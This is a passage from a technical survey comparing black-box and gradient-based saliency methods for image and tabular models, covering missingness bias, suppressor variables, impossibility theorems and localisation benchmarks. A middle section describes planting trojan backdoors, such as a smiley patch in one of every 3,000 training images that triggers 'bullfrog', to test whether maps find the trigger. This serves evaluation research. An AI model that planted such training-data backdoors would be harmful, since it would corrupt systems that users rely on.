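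The same experiments show how much strange inputs can distort an evaluation. Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that were enough to preserve a model's prediction about a pair of sentences. The best sets left the ordinary model 1.5 points more confident on average than the full text did, and the model trained on masked texts 15.4 points less confident. The ordinary model seems easier to explain mainly because odd fragments can push its confidence close to 100%.

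### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct what it returns. Their method, MCal, takes the list $z$ of raw class scores for a masked input and calculates new ones:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ are chosen to minimize the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction on a masked input and the model's prediction on the clean input. With $m$ classes there are $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, or 20 for a four-class brain scan model, and fitting takes seconds. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Since the bias grows with the share of features removed, the recommendation is to fit a separate correction for each share.

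They tested MCal on eight medical data sets. ViT-B16 classified brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue; the language model Llama-3.1-8B answered two sets of medical exam questions; and XGBoost made predictions from three tables of patient data. The figures below are values of $B$. The brain scan row again comes from the preprint.

| Data | Unchanged model | Retrained | Built-in support for missing parts | MCal |
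|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal often did better than retraining, but not on the brain scans. When it used the same correction no matter what share of the input was removed, instead of a separate correction for each share, it usually did worse than retraining.

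Surprisingly, built-in support for missing values doesn't guarantee that a model responds to them neutrally. XGBoost accepts empty cells, yet leaving cells empty doubled the bias on the breast cancer data compared with filling in averages, and it also made the bias worse on a table of fetal heart recordings. A likely reason is that XGBoost learns which branch a missing value should follow from the training data, and a complete table has no missing values to learn from.

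Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy on masked inputs also improved. The values of $B$ alone can't establish the conclusion, because suitable offsets could restore the class frequencies even if the individual predictions were random. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in the corrected model also preserved its predictions better. None of the eight tasks resembles ImageNet, where 1,000 classes would require fitting about a million numbers, with a serious risk of overfitting.

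MCal needs the model's output scores for many pairs of clean and masked inputs, so it can't be used with a service that returns only a label or a written answer. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini using the scores its interface returns. LIME then gave more weight to medically relevant words such as "hematuria", though no clinician checked the result.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct a different fault. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. They measure how much a set of features $S$ helps a model by the improvement in its average loss when it sees $S$ instead of a fully masked input, and prove that this improvement equals

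$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term measures how far the prediction on a fully masked input is from the true class frequencies. The second measures how much information the prediction from $S$ gives about the right answer $Y$, and the third is the calibration error. Only the second term describes the evidence in $S$, so poor calibration on masked inputs makes useful features look less useful.

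This result concerns averages over a data set, and the paper's theorem for single maps is too loose to help. It bounds the mean squared error of a map by twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. At $\delta = 0.05$ the square-root term alone is 4.9, but two sets of Shapley values for a probability can never differ by more than 4 on this measure.

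ReCalX corrects the miscalibration by dividing the raw scores by a number called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. The temperature depends on which range the removed share of the input falls in. When black filled the removed regions, ReCalX cut a ResNet50's largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. A single temperature fitted on clean pictures raised the transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX also made LIME maps less sensitive to tiny changes in the picture. In a table of electricity prices, retraining without the three top-ranked features raised the loss by 33% when corrected Shapley values set the ranking, and by 24% when uncorrected values did.

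ReCalX needs a few hundred labeled examples. It works on probabilities alone, because dividing their logarithms by the temperature gives the same result as dividing the raw scores. But a temperature never changes which class ranks first. If masking causes the model to classify a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX can only lower the model's confidence in that answer, whereas MCal can change it.

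### Which gradient methods avoid the problem?

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM use the original photograph, with no removed regions to fill, so missingness bias can't affect them. SmoothGrad adds mild noise to the photograph but doesn't remove any of it.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and its scores depend on which one is chosen. In a linear model, a white pixel with value 1 and weight 1 scores 1 against a black baseline, 0.5 against grey and 0 against white, whether Integrated Gradients or single-pixel Occlusion calculates the score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines this choice for path-based gradient methods, and Jain and colleagues cite its finding that the maps are quite sensitive to the baseline's colour.

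Integrated Gradients may be less prone to the crossword effect. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) notes that the method's straight path alters all pixels equally. With a black baseline, the halfway point is a darker version of the photograph, without hard-edged holes that could form a crossword-like grid. The darker photograph may still be unlike the images the network was trained on.

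Optimised masks use gradients to choose which parts of the input to remove, but they are still fully subject to the errors that removal introduces. When Jain and colleagues used gradient descent to find the best mask for the ResNet-50, the maps did no better than random ones in the top-patch test, just like LIME's. Gradients didn't help because the method still scored each mask by the network's response to blackened patches.

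Predictions can drift on masked inputs, an error that can affect most black-box methods but not the plain gradient. The arbitrary baseline is a problem for any method that compares an input with a version missing some part, so it isn't a fault of gradients as such. The plain gradient avoids both problems only because it doesn't measure what happens without a feature, which is also why it gives both gazelles a score of zero.

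## Which failures do both families share?

Even if a method could remove features without disturbing the model, it would still have to summarise the model's behaviour in one score per feature. This causes errors whether or not the method uses gradients.

### Features that only correct other features

Suppose a clinic wants to detect a disease with signal $z$. A blood marker $x_1$ contains the signal plus a disturbance $d$ that has nothing to do with the disease. A second measurement, $x_2$, records only the disturbance:

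$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

The model $f$ is ideal because it recovers the signal exactly. It must use $x_2$ to do so, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

For a patient with $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, the methods give these scores:

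| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (with its sign), SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion, LIME with equal weights, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | 4 | −3 |

In general, the gradient gives $x_2$ a score of −1 and the methods in the second row give it $-x_2$. A patient with the same disease signal but a disturbance of 30 would get scores of 31 and −30 from those methods, so an irrelevant quantity largely determines how strong the map looks.

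*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and age then gets a high score. In photographs, a patch of background can help a model correct for the lighting on an object.

The suppressor can even outrank the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study the best linear classifier for two features with correlated noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the informative feature's weight, so it can be more than twice as large in magnitude. They derive nonzero suppressor scores for the gradient,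 LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, whereas the method's definition gives the weight times the input's difference from the baseline, but the suppressor still gets a nonzero score under that definition.

Deletion tests don't expose the problem. Setting $x_2$ to zero in the clinic's model leaves $z + d$, which is off by $d$. The prediction gets worse, so the test confirms that $x_2$ is important.

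### Suppressors in images

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested both families on 100 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined a pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor of random strength, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one. By their definition, a correct map marks only pixels that carry the class pattern.

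They scored the maps by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME's median stayed near 0.6 even when the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box method that passes the output back through the layers. Averaged over many images, the maps from LIME, SHAP, LRP and the gradient all marked the upper right corner.

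Four methods that use the training data came close to a perfect score. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the data set. In the clinic's example, $x_2$ gets $\mathrm{cov}(d, z) = 0$ and $x_1$ gets the variance of $z$. A black-box user with many suitable real inputs can compute Pattern from the model's outputs on them, but gradients alone aren't enough.

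In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear tasks and 16 attribution methods. Their networks had to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped figures in 64-by-64-pixel images, with 40,000 images per data set. The background was pixel-by-pixel noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates the pixels around a figure with those underneath it, which turns the surrounding pixels into suppressors. In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on unsmoothed noise.

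In two of the four tasks, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds. The figures had sharp outlines, so this result probably makes the attribution methods look worse than they are. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) show that edge filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions because the lesions had no clear edges.

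### Right about the model, wrong about the disease

One can defend a score of $-x_2$ as correct, because the clinic's model does subtract $x_2$ and its predictions will go wrong if the instrument that measures $x_2$ breaks. Wilming and colleagues (2021) accept that such scores can be useful for debugging.

The dispute is partly about two different changes. If the disturbance itself changes, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ change and the output stays the same, but if someone edits only the recorded value of $x_2$, the output changes. Gradients and masks both correctly measure the effect of editing single values, but it is a mistake to conclude from that effect that $x_2$ is related to the disease.

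Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature. The saliency score fits both explanations, and more queries of the same kind won't show which is correct without information about the data.

Haufe and colleagues propose a necessary condition for using scores this way, which is that a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. However, if this applies to one feature at a time, it is too strict for models that combine features. Gjølbye and colleagues construct an example with independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, both symmetric around zero, and a disturbance $d$:

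$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. Clark and colleagues treat only $x_3$ as a suppressor, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also uninformative about the target on their own, so the condition would rule out all three features. They avoid this by also counting features that they linked to the target when they built the data, which isn't possible for real photographs.

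The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers the product $s_1 s_2$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest score. In simulations, LIME and KernelSHAP also gave the suppressor substantial scores.

Gjølbye and colleagues offer a partial remedy called PatternLocal. It fits a local linear surrogate, as LIME does, then finds how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among real examples close to the input. In their simulation, PatternLocal reduced the score of $x_3$ almost to zero. On the figure-recognition images, it clearly beat the other methods in most nonlinear settings. But when the figures moved and rotated on a smoothed background, it was no better than the edge filters.

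The proof that PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method gives nearby examples more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, this weighting makes the features almost uncorrelated, and the scores become proportional to the surrogate's weights again. PatternLocal therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood as well as suitable training data. It also assumes that the images are aligned, which is true of medical scans but usually not of ordinary photographs.

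### The impossibility theorem

Even without suppressors, a score can fail to show simple facts about the model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are several baselines. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

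The theorem concerns the model's behaviour as one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. It assumes that the feature can take any value in this range and somewhat beyond it, and that some baseline values lie just outside the range. The model class must also include models that combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

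Suppose someone must decide from the scores alone which of two behaviours the model has. By the theorem, no decision rule can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise the first behaviour with at least 80% probability, its guaranteed probability of recognising the second is at most 20%.

Models with a single feature are enough to show why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Each model below joins its listed outputs with straight lines:

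| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires a score of $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for all three models, although raising the feature raises the output of one, lowers that of another and doesn't affect the third. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must still get the same score. Changing the function outside the range can produce any score, whatever the function does inside it.

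So a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The scores alone couldn't establish this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

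The guarantee covers every model in the class, including unusual ones, so trained networks might be easier to interpret. To see whether simple models are easier, Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50% of cases if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between ½ and 1. This is true for baselines with a mean of zero, but not for every baseline they allow. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.87, the signs differ in only about 1% of cases.

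Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, and took 20 test examples per collection. For each feature, they tried 20 values within 10% of its range on either side to see whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they checked how well the scores predicted these results.

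SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small noise did much better on some of the tabular datasets, as one would expect from methods that measure local behaviour. On images, every method was close to chance. The image tests used single pixels as features, and SHAP had to approximate each pixel's score by hiding groups of pixels, so we can't tell from these tests how well larger patches would have worked.

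SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline, whereas this experiment concerns small changes near the input. They fail here because their scores measure a different quantity, not because the scores are miscalculated. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, LIME or Occlusion, which aren't complete in general, but these methods aren't necessarily reliable either. Occlusion, for example, also gives 0.5 to all three models in the table.

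### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what you can learn from the scores, but someone with only black-box access can also query the model in the range of interest and look at its outputs. In the table above, one query at 1.2 distinguishes the three models.

One can test whether a model ignores a feature by trying random values of it within a range and checking whether the output changes. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and somewhere in a range of width $\delta$ it differs from its original value by at least $\varepsilon$, then it differs from that value over a stretch of length at least $\varepsilon/L$. Each random query therefore detects the dependence with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 20%, and 11 queries detect it more than 90% of the time. If the output is constant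 over the range, the test never reports a dependence.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For an example with ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. The user also has to know which features to test, and people often make a saliency map because they don't know which features matter.

### When features work together

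A bank's model might refuse a loan because the applicant's income is low and debts are high. If the model refuses only when both are true, fixing either problem gets the loan approved. If either is enough for a refusal, the applicant has to fix both.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the two reasons are present and 0 if they are absent, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. The two rules are $x_1 x_2$ (AND) and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ (OR). The table adds a model that averages the features, and explains the input (1, 1) against a baseline of 0:

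| Model | Neither present | One present | Both present | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, equal-weight LIME | Occlusion, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the AND model, adding the first feature raises the output by 0 and adding the second raises it by 1. For OR, the first raises it by 1 and the second by 0. Shapley values average over both orders, so each feature gets 0.5 in both models. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because each feature's gradient along the path is $t$ for AND and $1 - t$ for OR, and both integrals equal 0.5. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features equally must assign 0.5 to each feature in all three models.

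Occlusion and the gradient distinguish AND from OR, but they give AND the same scores as the sum $x_1 + x_2$, even though removing both features lowers the sum by 2 and AND by only 1. Total Sobol indices are 2/3 for each feature in both AND and OR, so they show that the features interact but not how.

Four queries provide the missing number:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. A map with one score per feature cannot show it. Reporting it for every pair of cells on a 7-by-7 grid would take 1,176 more numbers, and groups of three or more cells would add to that. The pairwise HSIC scores that Novello and colleagues calculate can recover some of this information.

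### Unstable and conflicting maps

Interactions also help explain why LIME's maps change from run to run. If the output is a linear function of the mask, every sufficiently large set of masks gives the same fit, apart from the effect of the penalty on large coefficients. Otherwise, the fit depends on which masks LIME draws. For the OR model, equal-weight LIME's scores have a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ random masks, or 0.05 with 100 masks. For the average model, the standard error is zero. KernelSHAP varies for the same reason when it samples masks. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients don't vary between runs because they use no random sampling.

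Methods in both families can give similar inputs different explanations. For the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number at (1, 1.01) and all of it to the second at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley values stay at 0.5 each. However, Wilming and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola that found that two black-box methods, LIME and SHAP, did not reliably give similar inputs similar explanations.

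Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (*Robust Explainability*, 2021) consider it crucial that a small change to the input not significantly change the map if the decision stays the same. This requirement makes sense for a user who wants reproducible results, but it can conflict with giving correct advice. Suppose a model accepts any $x$ below −1 or above 1. At $x = 0.01$ the shortest way to acceptance is to raise $x$, and at −0.01 it is to lower it. A continuous score that indicates the right direction at both points must be zero somewhere between them, where it wrongly indicates that no change is needed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a general proof by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attribution methods can fail in this way.

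Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. For roughly normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 means that two methods rank about a third of feature pairs in opposite orders.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because sensitivities and contributions are different quantities. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct before choosing between their assumptions. They also interpret the impossibility theorem as proof that disagreement is unavoidable, but it doesn't show this, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients could agree on every input and still fail to answer the question.

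When the maps disagree, a company that has to justify a decision could show only the most convenient one. Developers can also build models that mislead explanation methods of either family.

Comparing several methods is therefore a weak safeguard, because maps that agree may share the same fault. In the clinic's example, Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a score of −3. If two maps conflict, the user learns only that at least one of them doesn't answer the user's question.

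## Which family finds the right evidence when the answer is known?

Insertion and deletion scores grade removal-based methods by removing parts of the picture, and randomisation tests only check whether a map depends on the model. To check whether a map is right, researchers need cases where they already know what evidence the model uses. They can create such cases by deliberately introducing a fault into a model or by making the pictures themselves.

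A weaker alternative is to have an expert mark the object or the disease in an ordinary picture. This shows where the evidence ought to be, but not what the model uses. If a model recognised gazelles by the grass behind them, a map that correctly highlighted the grass would score badly.

### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a model through its training data so that a particular trigger in the input causes a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues used trojans to test attribution methods. They pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch, such as a smiley, into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't simply learn to react to sharp borders. A smiley anywhere in a picture then made the trained network answer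 "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures with trigger patches, using a ResNet50 and a VGG19. Ten of the methods use gradients and six alter the input. The score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask equal to 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. An edge detector was the baseline.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Five others beat it on average, by modest margins: the plain gradient and four methods that need only queries, which were LIME, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation (which replaces features with a baseline) and feature permutation (which swaps feature values between pictures). So every black-box method except KernelSHAP beat the edge detector on average, or five of six, compared with one of the ten gradient-based methods. Casper and colleagues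 used off-the-shelf implementations, so some of the poor results may come from default settings.

This is the clearest result in favour of black-box methods, but the test suits them. The trigger is one compact square, so the image lacks the duplicate evidence that makes Occlusion miss both gazelles. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that Occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

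The correlation also favours solid patches over speckle. The trigger covers 8.2% of the picture. A map that marked only a random tenth of the trigger's pixels would mark nothing incorrectly, yet its correlation with the mask would be only 0.30. A map that marked a square 96 pixels wide centred on the trigger, more than twice the trigger's area, would get 0.63. Part of the gap between the families may therefore come from the measure.

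Two of the four patch trojans work only on one kind of picture. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but doesn't do this to other objects. Because the prediction depends on the wallet as well as the star, a correct map should mark some of both, but the test would count the marks on the wallet as an error.

Finding a planted trigger is also probably easier than finding a real fault, since trojans tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and label. A saliency map can mark a trigger only in a picture that contains one. For users without such a picture, Casper and colleagues tested tools that generate candidate triggers. Even with the best tool, fewer than half the participants picked the right trigger from eight options.

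### A backdoor benchmark without black-box methods

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that an earlier trojan test didn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, uses a clean copy and a triggered copy of each picture. It replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest in the triggered copy with the corresponding pixels from the clean copy. If the map found the trigger, the network should return to the right label. Using pixels from the same photograph avoids adding black squares, which can make a network mistake a flatworm for a crossword puzzle.

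On three image datasets, methods that use input gradients directly or integrate them along a path generally beat Grad-CAM and the related method FullGrad at locating a semi-transparent watermark. SmoothGrad was among the best. Grad-CAM was more competitive when the triggers were invisible and differed from image to image.

However, all nine methods in the benchmark use gradients. Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP, Occlusion and optimised masks because of the computation they require and earlier doubts about their reliability, so the benchmark can't show that gradient methods are better than black-box ones. They recommend "fine-grained perturbation-based" methods for defending against backdoors, but they seem to mean methods such as SmoothGrad, which compute gradients at altered inputs.

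The watermark results suggest that coarse maps have trouble with fine triggers, and black-box methods that use large cells may have the same weakness. The gradient and path methods localised better when they explained raw class scores instead of probabilities, although the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. This could matter to people who can only query a model, since many of them get only probabilities, but nobody in this study measured whether that harms black-box maps.

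### Grids with the connections cut

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, put four photographs together in a two-by-two grid and asked each method to explain the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the right cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}.$$

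A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

In an ordinary network, all four photographs can affect the output. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, for example, features of one may raise the score for the other, and a map that marks both may be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, which processes each photograph separately, with its own classification head. The other three photographs then can't affect the explained output, so any attribution to them is wrong.

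The tests used a VGG11 and a ResNet18, with 2,000 maps per method. On DiFull, the gradient methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph can't change the output. It can make mistakes only where a patch overlaps the border between cells, and with 16-pixel patches moved 8 pixels at a time, the error extends at most 8 pixels into a neighbouring cell 224 pixels wide.

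A high DiFull score shows only that a map marks the right photograph. The map could mark random pixels inside that photograph and still score 1, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't judge attributions within the right cell. Guided backpropagation also had a nearly perfect score, although it failed the weight randomisation test.

RISE did poorly in every setting. Rao and colleagues explain that pixels outside the right photograph receive credit whenever they share a mask with pixels inside it. But their score also puts RISE at a disadvantage, because RISE gives an irrelevant pixel the mean output $m$ instead of zero. If the outputs are probabilities and the masks keep half the picture, no pixel can score more than about $2m$:

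$$\phi_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,z_i]}{p} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{p} = 2m.$$

The best possible RISE map would therefore have $2m$ throughout the right cell and $m$ in the other three, which gives $L = 2/(2+3) = 0.4$. Subtracting $m$ from every pixel would raise the map's score to 1.

Sampling error probably contributed as well. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, so their random error was two to three times as large as that of Petsiuk and colleagues, who used 4,000 or 8,000. The RISE maps located the right photograph well in about half the cases and were noisy in the rest.

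On ordinary grids, where the connections remain, gradient methods also did badly at the input layer. Positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Occlusion improved at later layers too, but covering part of an internal feature map requires more than black-box access.

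Blurring the finished map also helped. On the VGG11, a heavily blurred Integrated Gradients map of the input beat Grad-CAM, which suggests that the unblurred map contained the right information but was noisy. Blurring gradient times input maps helped on the VGG11 but not on the ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside a network and can scramble the signs of contributions. Adding batch normalisation to a VGG11 removed the benefit there too.

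A follow-up study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), repeated the tests on the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152. As before, Occlusion did well on DiFull, and RISE did poorly throughout.

### Birds with removable parts

Grids can show only which photograph matters, but *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether a map finds the right parts of an object. The dataset contains 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can remove any part cleanly. The training pictures included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not a new kind of input for the network.

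They scored three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is high if a map marks the parts that are enough to identify the species and leaves out irrelevant ones.
- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts with how far the class score falls when each part is removed alone. A score of 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity measures whether maps for two other species mark the parts that the bird shares with each. Guessing gives about 0.5.

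The table gives the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), in that order.

| Method | Needs gradients | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.95, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.67, 0.59, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.98, 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.84, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.80, 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, in the last layers | 0.91, 0.74, 0.81 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.78, 0.48 |
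| RISE | No | 0.79, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.73, 0.56, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.61, 0.75 |
| LIME | No | 0.91, 0.86, 0.90 | – | – |

LIME found the relevant parts about as well as Integrated Gradients. The published results give it zeros for correctness and contrastivity, which pull its overall average down to about 0.3. Those zeros don't measure its accuracy, because Hesse and colleagues treated LIME as a method that only marks areas as important or unimportant. The standard software displays its results that way, but its coefficients could have ranked the parts.

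RISE was less complete than Integrated Gradients, perhaps because its coarse maps can't separate an eye from a beak, and it was worse at telling species apart, especially on the ResNet-50. But it scored higher for correctness on the VGG16, and its correctness score of 0.79 on the ViT was the highest in the benchmark. That corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, so even the best ranking of the parts was only moderately accurate.

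The correctness score isn't fully independent of how the methods work, because it removes one part at a time, as Occlusion does. The pictures look natural after the removal, which avoids missingness bias, but both the score and Occlusion treat each part's importance as separate and so miss duplicate evidence. Hesse and colleagues state this assumption, and they did not test Occlusion.

BagNet, a network that classifies small image patches separately and combines the results, had the highest average score, 0.90. Its map comes directly from the patch results. Switching to a model that is easier to explain improved the maps more than any change of saliency method did on the standard networks.

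### Eight networks and an object box

The FunnyBirds results vary with the network. Nishankar and colleagues examined this more systematically, using ordinary photographs, 13 methods and eight networks. The localisation test they ran on all 13 methods is the pointing game, which counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel falls inside one about 61% of the time.

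| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | EfficientViT-B2 | Mean over eight networks | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
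| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slower black-box methods bring little practical gain. That is fair on average, but LIME had the best worst-case result of the 13 methods. Its score never fell below 0.80, while Grad-CAM's fell below chance on one network, EfficientViT-B2. That network uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information over the whole picture, which probably makes its last feature maps a poor guide to location.

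Rankings on one network only weakly predict rankings on another. The average correlation between rankings on two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause. With only eight networks, a statistical test could separate SmoothGrad from the plain gradient and gradient times input, but not from any black-box method.

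The test of stability under small changes to the picture shows a larger difference, but it is between two black-box methods. RISE scored between 0.19 and 0.44 on the eight networks and LIME between 1.3 and 3.2, where lower is more stable. SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, scored between 0.24 and 0.70, but the worst scores also came from gradient-based methods. VarGrad reached 73.5 on one transformer and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, reached 17.2 on another, mostly because of a few pictures with extreme values.

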